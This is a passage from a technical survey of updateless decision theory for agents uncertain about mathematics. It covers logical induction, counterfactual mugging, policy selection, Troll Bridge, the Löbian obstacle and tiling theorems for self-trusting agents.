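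With ordinary evidence, a poor prior does less harm. In the version of the mugging with biased coins, an updateless agent behaved as if it had updated on the coin's bias, provided that Omega considered only the coin the agent saw. Demski and colleagues want something similar for reasoning. Let $\phi$ now stand for the agent's taking a certain action in one branch, and let $o$ range over all the branches. Then

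$$E(u \mid \phi) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \phi)\, E(u \mid \phi, o).$$

If $\phi$ changes neither the probabilities of the branches nor the expected utility in any branch but one, only that branch's term in the sum matters to the choice. The agent then acts as if it had updated on being in that branch. It would trust its finished calculations almost all the time, and return to its earlier beliefs only when its action in one branch affected what it received in another.

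Demski and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to achieve this for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. Part of the difficulty is that the prior also determines whether one branch affects another. Prices that are arbitrary about pi can be arbitrary about these effects too. On day one they might imply that sailing into shallow water will bring the skipper a reward in some other branch, which would give her an apparently good reason to ignore her arithmetic.

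One could use later, better-informed prices as the prior. But the longer the agent waits, the more logical coins it will have settled, and the less it can gain from Omega.

### Branches that contradict arithmetic

A world in which the coin landed tails follows the usual laws, and Omega pays a definite amount there. But if the digit of pi is even, a world where it is odd contradicts arithmetic. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so we can derive that Omega pays \$100 in that world, that it pays nothing, and that it pays a million.

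An inductor's prices give a conditional probability for an impossible branch until the inductor refutes it. Suppose "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents and "the digit is odd and Omega pays me" costs 49. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 98% chance of payment if the digit is odd. Once the calculation shows that the digit is even, both prices go to zero and the ratio means nothing. Even before then, the ratio reflects only the consequences of an odd digit that traders have noticed, and more reasoning about the impossible branch may only lead to the contradiction sooner.

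Embedded agents have a related difficulty with their own actions. In a problem from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. It has access to its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it found a proof of the sentence "If I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing." It would take the \$5. Then "I take the \$10" would be false, and since a false statement implies anything, "if I take the \$10, I get nothing" would be true. So the agent can prove that if the sentence has a proof, the sentence is true.

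Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the sentence. The bad proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough under these rules finds it and takes the \$5. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent's reasoning about what would happen if it took the \$10 remains valid as long as it never does. Adding a small random chance of taking the other bill does not reliably help. If the agent expects to take the \$10 only when a fault has damaged its circuits, it may correctly conclude that taking the \$10 is associated with bad results.

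An updateless agent faces two difficulties when its decision depends on a logical coin. It must work out what would follow from an action that it may be able to prove it won't take, and it must do so for a branch that it may be able to prove impossible.

### Treating a state of belief as an observation

A policy can specify "pay, even after working out that the digit is even" only if its actions can depend on what the agent has worked out. Demski and colleagues point out that this includes how far the agent has got with each inference, as well as the facts it knows. They therefore let a policy give an action for each complete state of belief. For an inductor, that state is the full list of the day's prices.

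An inductor that prices only a thousand sentences to the nearest cent has about $10^{2004}$ possible lists of prices, far more than any table could hold. More storage would not solve a second problem. To judge a policy from its prior, the inductor needs a probability for each list it might later arrive at, so it needs prices for sentences of the form "on day 50 my prices will be as follows". But it prices only finitely many sentences on any one day, and a sentence that sets out that day's prices is longer than any of them because it has to quote them all. Running the inductor for another day doesn't help, because it prices longer sentences but its list of prices grows too.

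Sam Eisenstat proposed a repair in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe under the name *Bayesian Logical Induction*. On a given day, traders buy and sell only a limited set of sentences. Eisenstat calls these sentences small and the rest large. All sentences that describe a complete list of prices are large. If he draws the line in the right place, he can assign any prices to the large sentences without letting an efficient trader exploit the market. He uses this freedom to make the large sentences describe the inductor's own future.

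The construction begins with an inductor whose daily prices already obey the basic rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat rounds its prices so that each day has a finite number of possible lists, and then imposes these conditions:

1. Small sentences keep their rounded prices.
2. If the inductor assumes that its prices on some later day will be the list $L$, it gives every sentence the price it has in $L$.
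3. If it assumes lists for several later days, the last of them counts.
4. Today's price for a sentence is the average of the prices it might have tomorrow, weighted by today's probability for each list:

$$P_{\text{today}}(\phi) = \sum_L P_{\text{today}}(\text{tomorrow's prices are } L)\; L(\phi).$$

Suppose "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today, and there is a 40% chance of finishing the calculation overnight. Tomorrow's price might then be \$1 with probability 0.2, zero with probability 0.2, and still 50 cents with probability 0.6. The average is $0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.5$, as the last condition requires.

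Under these conditions, an inductor that has thought for another day has the same prices as if it had observed "my new prices are $L$" and done a Bayesian update. Tomorrow's price list can therefore serve as an observation, as the barometer reading did for the skipper. The inductor can ask today how good it would be to pay Omega if it finds tomorrow that the price of "the digit is even" is \$1, at least if it also has sensible beliefs about what paying would lead to.

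These conditions are not enough, however. An inductor can satisfy the averaging rule by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Its large sentences would then rule out any change, even though its small ones would usually imply that prices will move. As Demski and colleagues say, something more must connect the two kinds of belief. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor comes to trust its own later prices, but their result is about what it learns eventually and does not provide this connection.

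The agent also needs beliefs about its own choices, such as "if my prices are $L$ and I then hand over the money, Omega will have paid me in the other case". This sentence is also large because it contains $L$, so trading has not made its price sensible. Martín Soto and Abram Demski had already looked for extra conditions of this sort in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, presented at a symposium in 2023. They found conditions that let them define a version of updateless decision theory for an agent with logical uncertainty. Demski and colleagues say it was not a very good version. It also did not yield a *tiling* theorem, which is a proof that the agent would not want to change the design of its later selves.

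Demski and colleagues have since suggested that two conditions might help. The first, which Soto proposed, is that an agent confident of a general rule should be equally confident of each instance, including instances too long for it to price. An agent that believes "Omega always keeps its word" would then believe that Omega keeps its word in the case where the agent's prices are $L$. The second is that the expected value of $A + B$ should equal the expected value of $A$ plus that of $B$. They conjecture that some combination of these conditions with Eisenstat's would allow a tiling theorem, but have not proved one.

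### Can a predictor consult impossible arithmetic?

The goal of full updatelessness about mathematics may itself be at fault. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a forum post written partly from a discussion with Demski, argues that this goal may be unattainable. The post considers an inductor that has run long enough to know the distant digit before Omega asks about it. Such an agent can do very well. It refuses to pay if the digit is one for which Omega asks for money, but adopts a policy of paying if the digit is one for which Omega hands out a reward, which costs it nothing because it knows that Omega will never ask.

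The obvious objection is that Omega will recognize that in the imagined world where the digit is different, the agent's calculation would also come out differently, and the agent would refuse to pay. The post replies that there is no clean way to imagine such a world. An inductor takes account of every efficient trader. Some traders compute the digit by familiar methods, some use methods nobody has invented yet, and others work on encrypted data or check their results for tampering. To make all of them agree on a false digit, Omega would have to change everything connected with the digit, and eventually the whole of mathematics.

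Omega could instead change only the calculations it recognises, but then whether it pays an agent depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does. Suppose the true digit brings a reward, and two inductors know it equally well. Omega can find and alter the calculations inside the first, so in the imagined world this inductor accepts the false digit and refuses to pay. The second inductor's calculations are too obscure for Omega to find, so it still believes the true digit and would have paid. Omega therefore rewards only the second. The post calls this an unfair problem, since Omega has in effect tampered with one agent's prior and then judged it by the result. Demski and colleagues' tiling theorems exclude such cases by assuming that an agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves.

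The post's remaining advice is to update on everything that will stay the same in the predictor's imagined world and to choose a policy for the rest. In its example, Omega asks for \$1 if a certain bit is 0 and gives \$2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid. Beforehand, the agent can look at a second bit that matches the first one 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. Paying only when the second bit is 1 is worth 62.5 cents, so the agent should look. This is Good's result about free information, applied to policies instead of actions. It holds only if Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines the first bit coming out differently. If Omega would change both, the agent should choose its policy without looking.

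The argument against clean impossible worlds is persuasive for an agent that computes the digit before it answers, but it applies less to one that has to answer before it can compute the digit. Omega can find out what that second agent would do if told that the digit is even by running the agent's program, telling it so, and seeing whether it pays. This requires no false arithmetic, because the program answers before it can check the digit. The post itself accepts that an agent can get some of the benefits of updatelessness through policy selection, Demski's two-stage method in which a short computation chooses how the agent will use a longer one.

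### Judging choices instead of beliefs

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also give up logical omniscience, but they do not require the agent to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. They evaluate the agent by how these choices and estimates turn out.

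It compares the agent with a collection of *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs that recommend an option each time and promise a certain reward for taking it. A rational agent's own estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent may ignore it only if it has followed the recommendation again and again and found that the rewards fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

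Bets on pi show how the requirements work together. In round $t$ the agent can take either a sure payment $x_t$ or the value of the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent must eventually estimate that it will earn at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this promise also proves reliable, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least about one half too. Since its estimates must not be too high, the agent has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average. It can do that only by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and the sure payment when $x_t$ is above.

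Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, and soon has too little wealth to win again. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round $n$, such as $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$, so that it eventually gets another chance. Over time, each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount, but the total paid out in a single round shrinks towards zero. The resulting agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and they prove that some extra time is necessary.

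The theory also handles environments that predict the agent's choices. Suppose one option always gives a reward of one half, and the other gives 1 if the agent's own program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical facts would know which option it was going to take and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two requirements learns to take the first option almost every time, because it gets 0 whenever it takes the second, and the theory does not consider what the agent would have received from an option it did not take.

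According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent can't simply maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities, because it is hard to make claims about actions the agent doesn't take, as in the problem of the \$5 and \$10 bills. The agent could avoid this problem by sometimes choosing at random, but they don't think rationality should require this. They conjecture that logical inductors with some randomisation could serve as a basis for the kind of agent they propose.

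Their guarantees share the main weakness of logical induction. They cover only the agent's long-run behavior, so they don't require it to treat the digits of pi as even bets at the start. The theory is also deliberately short-sighted, since the agent has to learn what brings the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

This matters if the agent plays Omega's game in every round with a fresh digit. Whenever Omega asks for the \$10, a hypothesis can recommend refusing and predict that the agent will keep its money, and this prediction is always correct. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, and an evidential agent that already knows the digit is even keeps its \$10. So the agent would probably learn to refuse, and Omega would predict this and pay it nothing when the digit was odd.

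## Letting a short computation choose how to use a longer one

An agent that plays Omega's game repeatedly could notice how much refusing has cost it. Over a thousand rounds, each using a different digit of pi, about half the digits are even. An agent that always pays loses about \$5,000 on those rounds and collects about \$50,000 on the rest, for an average gain of about \$45 a round, compared with zero for an agent that always refuses.

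Abram Demski built a decision rule on this observation in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017). The agent keeps a finite list of strategies and calculates what each would have earned on average over all the rounds so far. It switches only if another strategy's average is higher by more than a small margin $\varepsilon$, which stops it from switching forever between two nearly equal strategies. Demski proved that if the effect of early mistakes fades in the long run and every strategy's average converges, the agent's own average ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the best on its list. Such an agent pays Omega even when it knows the digit, acting as if it did not know which round it is in.

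The rule's weakness is that somebody has to choose which rounds to average. If the list contains only the rounds with an even digit, paying averages −\$10 and the agent refuses, although its situation is exactly the same as before. The choice of sequence now matters as much as the choice of prior did for an updateless agent, and Demski could only suggest preferring the broader sequence as a rule of thumb. The agent also ignores lasting damage when it decides, even if one early decision affects every later round.

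### Two stages of reasoning

Later that year, Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) replaced the sequence of rounds with an early stage of the agent's own reasoning. Similarly, the skipper could spend five minutes at dawn deciding how she will use the depth of water at the harbour mouth before she calculates it. She might resolve to sail only if the calculation gives at least a metre of water under the keel. To decide this, she needs a sensible view of how far to trust her arithmetic, but she doesn't need an opinion about what the answer will be.

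Demski's agent takes its beliefs from a logical inductor, the market that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed. In round $n$ the agent takes four steps:

1. It runs the inductor to an early day $m = f(n)$. One possible choice is $f(n) = \log n$. With logarithms to base 10, rounded down, the early day for round 1,000,000 is day 6.
2. It uses the prices on day $m$ to estimate how well it would do with each program in a finite set $\Pi_n$, and picks the best. Each program takes in a list of prices and returns an action.
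3. It runs the inductor on to day $n$.
4. It gives the chosen program the prices from day $n$ and takes the action that the program returns.

In symbols, the agent picks the program

$$p_n = \arg\max_{p \in \Pi_n}\; E_m[\,U(x) \mid f(x) = m \text{ and the agent uses } p \text{ in round } x\,],$$

where $U(x)$ is the reward in round $x$ and $E_m$ is the expected value according to the prices on day $m$. The formula refers to an unspecified round $x$ because on day 6 the market may not yet trade any sentence long enough to mention round 1,234,567. The agent only considers that it is choosing for one of the rounds that day 6 serves. This should cost it little, because the program can look at prices about the actual round later.

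In a few rounds, which cannot be predicted from the day-$m$ prices, the agent ignores its estimates and picks a program from the set at random. A forum post, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes what can happen to an agent that never explores in this way. Suppose it can take \$5 or \$10, and a very rich trader bets that it would do badly if it took the \$10. The bet is void unless the agent takes the \$10. Because these bets keep the agent from taking the \$10, the trader never loses money and can make the same bet every day. If the agent occasionally chooses at random, it will sometimes take the \$10, and the bets for those days will be settled.

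An agent that tries out single actions at random can learn to choose badly. Suppose it keeps whichever bill it takes, \$5 or \$10, and also gets a much larger sum if a predictor no more powerful than itself expected it to take the \$5. The predictor cannot foresee a random trial, so the larger sum doesn't depend on which bill the agent tries. The \$10 always looks \$5 better, so the agent learns to take it and forgoes the larger sum. Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes trying out whole policies instead, chosen using an early day's prices. Anyone who reasons for longer can then predict the trial, so the agent learns what happens when others *expect* it to follow a given policy.

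The set of programs has to keep growing, or it might never include the best one, but it must grow slowly. Suppose the agent has one well-tested program that it correctly values at \$6. Each new program is really worth \$5, but the agent's early estimate is equally likely to be \$3 or \$7. With one new program in the set, the agent wrongly picks it half the time. With ten, the chance that at least one is estimated at \$7 is 99.9%, so the agent almost always picks a program that it overrates by \$2. The estimate for each program improves with time, but if new programs arrive fast enough, most of the set will always be too new to have reliable estimates.

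Slow growth lets the traders correct this. If the program with the highest price is regularly worth \$2 less than its price, a trader can make money by betting against every program priced within \$1 of the top, without guessing exactly which one the agent will choose. But the set must be small enough for the trader to go through it in the time it has. Demski did not work out how fast the set may grow, though he thought it quite likely that some rate works.

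### What the agent must not know yet

In the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent must not be able to work out the digit by the early day. If "the digit is even" still costs about 50 cents on that day, the agent picks a program that pays the \$10 even if the agent knows by day $n$ that the digit is even.

If Omega uses digits that are easier to compute, $f$ has to grow more slowly. If Omega used the same digit in every round, an agent with any $f$ that keeps growing would eventually know the digit and refuse from then on.

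*Two Major Obstacles* contains a related case, in which the agent learns something its predictor does not. The agent sees a bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes \$5 or \$10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, say \$100, provided the predictor thinks it would have taken the \$5 on a 0. An agent that decides after seeing the bit always takes the \$10, because taking the \$5 on a 0 gains it nothing extra, and on a 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. The policy of taking \$5 on a 0 and \$10 on a 1 averages \$57.50, and policy selection can find it if the agent picks its program before it learns the bit. People follow the same policy when they refuse to discuss secrets even if they have none, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one.

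In some problems, extra computing power makes an agent worse off. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with \$1 in the transparent box. The predictor runs an inductor to day $g(n)$, then puts \$10 in the opaque box if it assigns at least 95% probability to the agent taking only that box. The agent has until day $n$, much later, so it can repeat the predictor's calculation and learn what the box contains. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes brings \$1 more, so an agent that acts on its latest beliefs takes both. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only \$1.

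Now let the agent use policy selection in round 1,000,000. It picks its program on day 6, and the predictor stops on day 1,000. On day 6 the agent cannot tell what the predictor will conclude 994 days later. The predictor, however, can easily repeat six days of the agent's reasoning and see which program it picked. If the agent's early prices reflect this connection, it compares its programs as follows:

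| Program the agent picks on day 6 | Opaque box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | Full | \$10 |
| Take both boxes | Empty | \$1 |
| Work out what the predictor did, then take whatever brings more | Empty | \$1 |
| Take only the opaque box with probability 96%, otherwise take both | Full | \$10.04 |

The third program does what the agent would have done without an early stage. The last one takes advantage of the predictor's 95% cutoff. A predictor can remove that opportunity by filling the box in proportion to its confidence. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $q$ and the predictor puts in $10q$ dollars, the average payoff is

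$$10q + (1 - q) = 1 + 9q,$$

so the agent does best by always leaving the \$1 behind.

If the agent had picked its program on day 2,000, it would already have worked out the prediction. It would then know what was in the box whichever program it considered, and taking both boxes would look \$1 better. So $f(n)$ has to be well below $g(n)$.

The short computation can also stop too early, because the agent has to trust the predictor before it can check the predictor's work. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains that an agent that acts only on proofs would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, but late enough to have verified that the predictor makes no mistakes. Probably no stopping point satisfies both conditions. An inductor can learn to trust a stronger reasoner without repeating its proofs, so there is probably a period when it knows enough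 to trust the predictor but doesn't yet know the prediction.

In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant them, but it would rather plant them than never exist. It will plant them if it picks its program before it can infer that it exists. If it starts out with sense data, or with axioms about itself, it may know from the first day that it exists, and then a smaller $f$ would not help.

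*XOR blackmail* tests whether an agent will pay for evidence that a disaster isn't coming, even though paying does nothing to prevent it. A predictor sends the agent a letter demanding \$1,000 if either the disaster is about to happen or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and would cost \$1 million. An evidential agent holding the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no disaster, and that if it refuses, there is one, so it pays. But an agent with this policy gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster, which costs it \$990 on average. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when the disaster is coming, and never pays.

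Here the agent must pick its program before it knows whether a letter has arrived. The chance of disaster is then 1% under every program, and the agent picks one that ignores the letter.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that policy selection apparently cannot solve for any choice of $f$. An agent gets 5 for staying put or 10 for safely crossing a bridge. If the agent crosses only because it is exploring at random in that round, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. In all other rounds the agent should cross, and an agent with sensible early beliefs will do so at first.

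But it can also reason about itself. Let $C$ be the sentence "if I cross, I get 0".

1. Suppose the agent has proved $C$ by the early day.
2. It then values crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the program it picks will stay.
3. If it crosses all the same, this must be an exploration round.
4. The troll blows up the bridge in exploration rounds, so the agent gets 0.
5. Therefore, if the agent has proved $C$, then $C$ is true.

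By Löb's theorem, which also led to the bad proof about the \$5 and \$10 bills, an agent that can prove step 5 can prove $C$. It then crosses only when exploring, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion, so its experience seems to confirm the proof. *Troll Bridge*, a later post on Eisenstat's results, says that an agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting the full reward, and then stop when it finds this argument.

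A smaller $f$ only delays the round in which the short computation finds the argument about the bridge. Omega can keep the digits too hard for $f(n)$ by using harder ones in later rounds, but the argument about the bridge does not get harder, so any $f$ that keeps growing will eventually be large enough to find it.

Demski had not checked this argument in detail when he published it, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment. Christiano suggested working out what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that in an inductor whose prices jump to \$1 as soon as a proof appears, this trader would immediately lose all its wealth. He agreed that someone should check the argument more thoroughly.

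The second step depends on the agent believing whatever it proves. If the market limits how much its traders can bet, the agent may still cross after proving $C$. Step 5 then no longer follows, so the argument does not prove $C$. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) acknowledges this approach but looks for a stronger solution, in which the agent crosses and still assigns probability 1 to everything it has proved.

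*Troll Bridge* also covers an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This agent would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion. A simpler agent that learns from rewards without proving anything can cross in every normal round if it starts out optimistic enough.

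Readers disagreed about whether the reasoning is faulty. One restated it for an agent that crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. Such a proof would show that the agent's own logic is consistent, which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove, so avoiding the bridge looks sane. A reply compared the agent to a chess player who assumes that he would make a certain move only if he had gone mad, and would therefore play the rest of the game terribly. The move looks insane to him only because he already rejects it, and he should first work out what it leads to.

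The chess comparison seems right to me, but it doesn't offer a fix. The agent explores to get evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid, and the troll punishes this exploration. If the agent stopped exploring, the problem with the \$10 bill would return, and problems like that are much more common than trolls.

### How early is early enough?

Demski himself called policy selection "just a dirty trick", because it depends on a good choice of $f$ but offers no guidance on how to choose it. Choosing $f$ presents the same problem as choosing which day's prices to treat as a prior, since early prices may be arbitrary and late ones may already reflect the coin's outcome.

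Suppose Omega used the parity of 7 + 8 instead of a distant digit of pi. The agent would pay only if it picked its program before it could do that sum. An inductor that knows so little might just as easily believe that Omega rewards agents that refuse. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier coins also has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could watch for games like Omega's from the start and decide what to do as soon as it detected one. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs are not good enough to detect them. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, proposed adding a level. The agent would rely on its beliefs from day $f(f(n))$ to choose how to use its beliefs from day $f(n)$, and on those to choose how to use its beliefs from day $n$. If $f$ is the base-10 logarithm, an agent in round 10 billion would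 pick its program on day 10, following instructions that it chose on day 1.

Demski replied that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. He thought mistakes in either direction could be serious, because an AI that ignores too much might hand control to beings we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little might miss opportunities to cooperate.

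Martín Soto was more pessimistic. He wrote that extra levels protect the agent more against learning something too soon, but also let a very early stage make more silly decisions. He considers the problem unsolvable in general, because the agent's beliefs are chaotic when it has updated on too little and harmful when it has updated on too much. To know in advance exactly which information to use, the agent would have to think for a long time, and so update on everything, or be lucky in its prior.

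This means no choice of $f$ is right for every possible problem, but an agent in a particular environment may not need one that is. Someone who has learned arithmetic but has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi is in a good position to deal with Omega, and many choices of $f$ would leave an agent in that position. Soto accepts that some choices may work better than others in the actual world.

Demski thinks the lack of a single right $f$ reflects a general feature of decision problems. Someone outside a problem can substitute a different agent and see what would happen. The agent inside cannot do this, but it can reason from an earlier state of its own beliefs, in which its choice was still open. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he concludes that each level of computing power gives a different account of what would follow from acting differently, and that some of these accounts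 are more useful than others but none is uniquely correct.

### Two agents that both choose early

In the problems that policy selection solves, the other party only responds to the agent's choice. Demski was much less sure what would happen in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One possible program cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the chance that the other player will cooperate. Two such players would push each other towards full cooperation, but this isn't stable, because each could gain by cooperating slightly less. A shrewd opponent might also refuse to cooperate until the agent adopted a more generous program.

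By 2019, Demski thought the difficulty was more fundamental. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he grants that choosing early helps an agent whose opponent waits to see its choice. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If the first driver has visibly committed to going straight, the second must swerve to avoid a crash. But if both drivers commit early, neither can take the other's choice into account. Demski compares this to writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate.

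Each agent also has a reason to choose earlier than the other. If one picks its program on day 6, the other gains by picking on day 5, because the first can then work out that choice and has to respond to it. The first would then do better to pick on day 4. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Choosing a whole program is also harder than choosing a single action, yet the agents are giving themselves less time to do it.

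Imagining that both agents choose from behind a veil of ignorance, where neither knows its own position, does not help. People who have lived in the same world for a long time have learned much the same things about it, so they can often assume that they share a prior. Without that learning, two agents have no reason to construct the same veil.

Demski suspected that agents have to learn how to deal with each other, by playing repeatedly or imagining it, and this means updating on what the other does. Learning does not guarantee a good result, since repeated games also have stable outcomes that are very bad for everyone. He still thought that agents should be updateless about what they observe, but being updateless about what they work out no longer seemed to him to make sense. He was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently. As an alternative, he considered an agent that begins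 as an ordinary learner and learns to act updatelessly where this helps.

### A program the agent cannot replace

After the early day, the agent is committed to the program it picked. The program may do much more computation, and it can use everything the inductor has learned by day $n$. That computation might even show that another program would have been a better choice.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that the program would still not need to replace itself, at least not with one that runs about as fast, because it could look up what the inductor expects the other program to do and do the same. Demski thought someone could probably prove a consistency result along these lines, but he did not prove one. Even then, the agent copies better programs only if the program it picked on the early day happens to do so.

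Suppose the skipper resolved at dawn to sail if the calculation showed at least a metre of water under the keel. At noon the result is 1.1 metres, but while working it out she realises that the swell at the harbour mouth will drop the boat by more than that. Her rule, which ignores the swell, still requires her to sail. She could have avoided this by resolving at dawn to do whatever seemed best at noon, but then she would also refuse to pay Omega if it asked for its \$10 at noon.

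She could also have decided at dawn to think until ten o'clock and choose her rule then. Demski's agent has the same option, because one of its programs might be "think for longer, then pick a program". *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that this makes policy selection similar to UDT 2, a proposal in which the agent decides how long to think before it chooses a policy.

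This works only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize how poor they are. Logical induction does not guarantee this, so the agent may commit to a program because of an arbitrary price. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without conflicting with its earlier self, but he thought policy selection was unlikely to lead to one.

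## Handing control to a later self that knows more

An agent that settles its policy before it has finished thinking is in much the same position as a skipper who takes on a pilot with local knowledge to steer her boat into an unfamiliar harbour, except that the agent's pilot is itself a few hours later. The skipper cannot say in advance which way the pilot will turn the wheel, and she would not need him if she could.

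Scott Garrabrant described the problem as one of delegation in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the standard models of updateless choice, the agent is logically omniscient, so it is as capable at the start as it will ever be. It can choose a policy once, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. An agent with logical uncertainty becomes more capable over time. Its first self cannot store a table covering everything its later selves might work out, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run. Garrabrant concludes that updatelessness about logic is hard because the agent hands control to a stronger reasoner that it does not understand, whereas updatelessness about observations is easy because the Agent hands control to a simple policy that it does understand.

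He argues that an agent whose earlier and later selves never conflict must have a single centre of control throughout its life. The first self must be able to follow this centre with the little it knows, and the later selves must keep serving it when they can do much more. The skipper's resolution to sail with a metre of water under the keel was such a centre. It was simple enough to adopt at dawn, but at noon it required her to ignore the swell.

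### Trust without prediction

Demski and colleagues define trust between selves precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They treat an agent at each decision as a separate party. One party *trusts* another if it could modify the other and does not prefer to. Trust is always relative to a particular list of possible modifications. Suppose the skipper has a padlock at dawn that would keep her boat on its mooring all day. She trusts her noon self to decide whether to sail if she does not prefer to use the padlock. A design *tiles* if an agent built to it always trusts its later selves in this way.

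An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem does not trust its later self. It can foresee that its later self will take both boxes and get little money, so it would gain by rewriting itself before the predictor examines it.

The two parties can be different agents. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to work with him on the problem, calls them the predecessor and the successor, and notes that researchers usually imagine one agent at two times. Demski and colleagues also want to know when people could justifiably trust an AI's decisions, and when an AI would be content to let people modify it or shut it down.

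In a 2013 draft on self-modifying AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff required a theory of trust to allow for an earlier self that cannot predict the later one's actions. They called this the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what a mind greater than one's own would do. The principle rules out, as a general method, listing everything the later self might do and checking each item. The earlier self has to base its trust on general facts about how the later self decides. The skipper lets the pilot steer because she knows that he wants to keep the boat afloat and that he knows the depths.

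### The Löbian obstacle

An agent might rely on the general fact that its successor acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only after proving, in some formal system $T$, that the action will achieve their goal. Such an agent needs to determine whether it can safely run a successor that follows the same rule and also uses $T$.

Let $\phi$ be the sentence "if the successor takes action $b$, the goal will be achieved". The first agent knows that the successor will take $b$ only after proving $\phi$. To conclude from this that $\phi$ is true, the first agent must prove in $T$ that if $T$ proves $\phi$, then $\phi$ holds. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the \$5 and \$10 bills, $T$ can prove this only if it can already prove $\phi$.

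The first agent therefore cannot approve the successor's choices in general. It has to find its own proof that each action is safe, which is the work it wanted to hand over. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. Even if the successor is perfectly reliable and reasons exactly as the first agent does, the first agent cannot show that the successor's proofs are worth acting on.

A proof-based agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose $T_1$ consists of $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and each later system extends the one before it in the same way. An agent that uses $T_2$ can trust one that uses $T_1$, which can trust one that uses $T_0$. An agent that starts with $T_5$ can have five successors, each able to prove less than the one before, but the last cannot approve a sixth. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* similarly reports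 that researchers know a decent amount about how to make proof-based agents tile, as long as the chain of deferral is finite.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that only needs to believe its successor's conclusions are probably right might therefore avoid the obstacle. He did not prove that any such agent tiles.

### Three theorems about updateless agents

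Demski and colleagues study the problem for agents that maximise expected utility from a prior. They begin with UDT 1.1, which chooses all the agent's responses together. They assume that for every action by which an agent modifies itself, another action looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to do so. Any policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. In the counterpart, the robot pretends to rewire itself and then chooses to do what the new wiring would have made it do.

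The first theorem assumes that the world is *fair*, meaning that an agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. A policy with self-modification is then worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers the policy with self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do, so the earlier self has no later decision to trust. The theorem covers only Garrabrant's easy case, in which the later selves follow a table.

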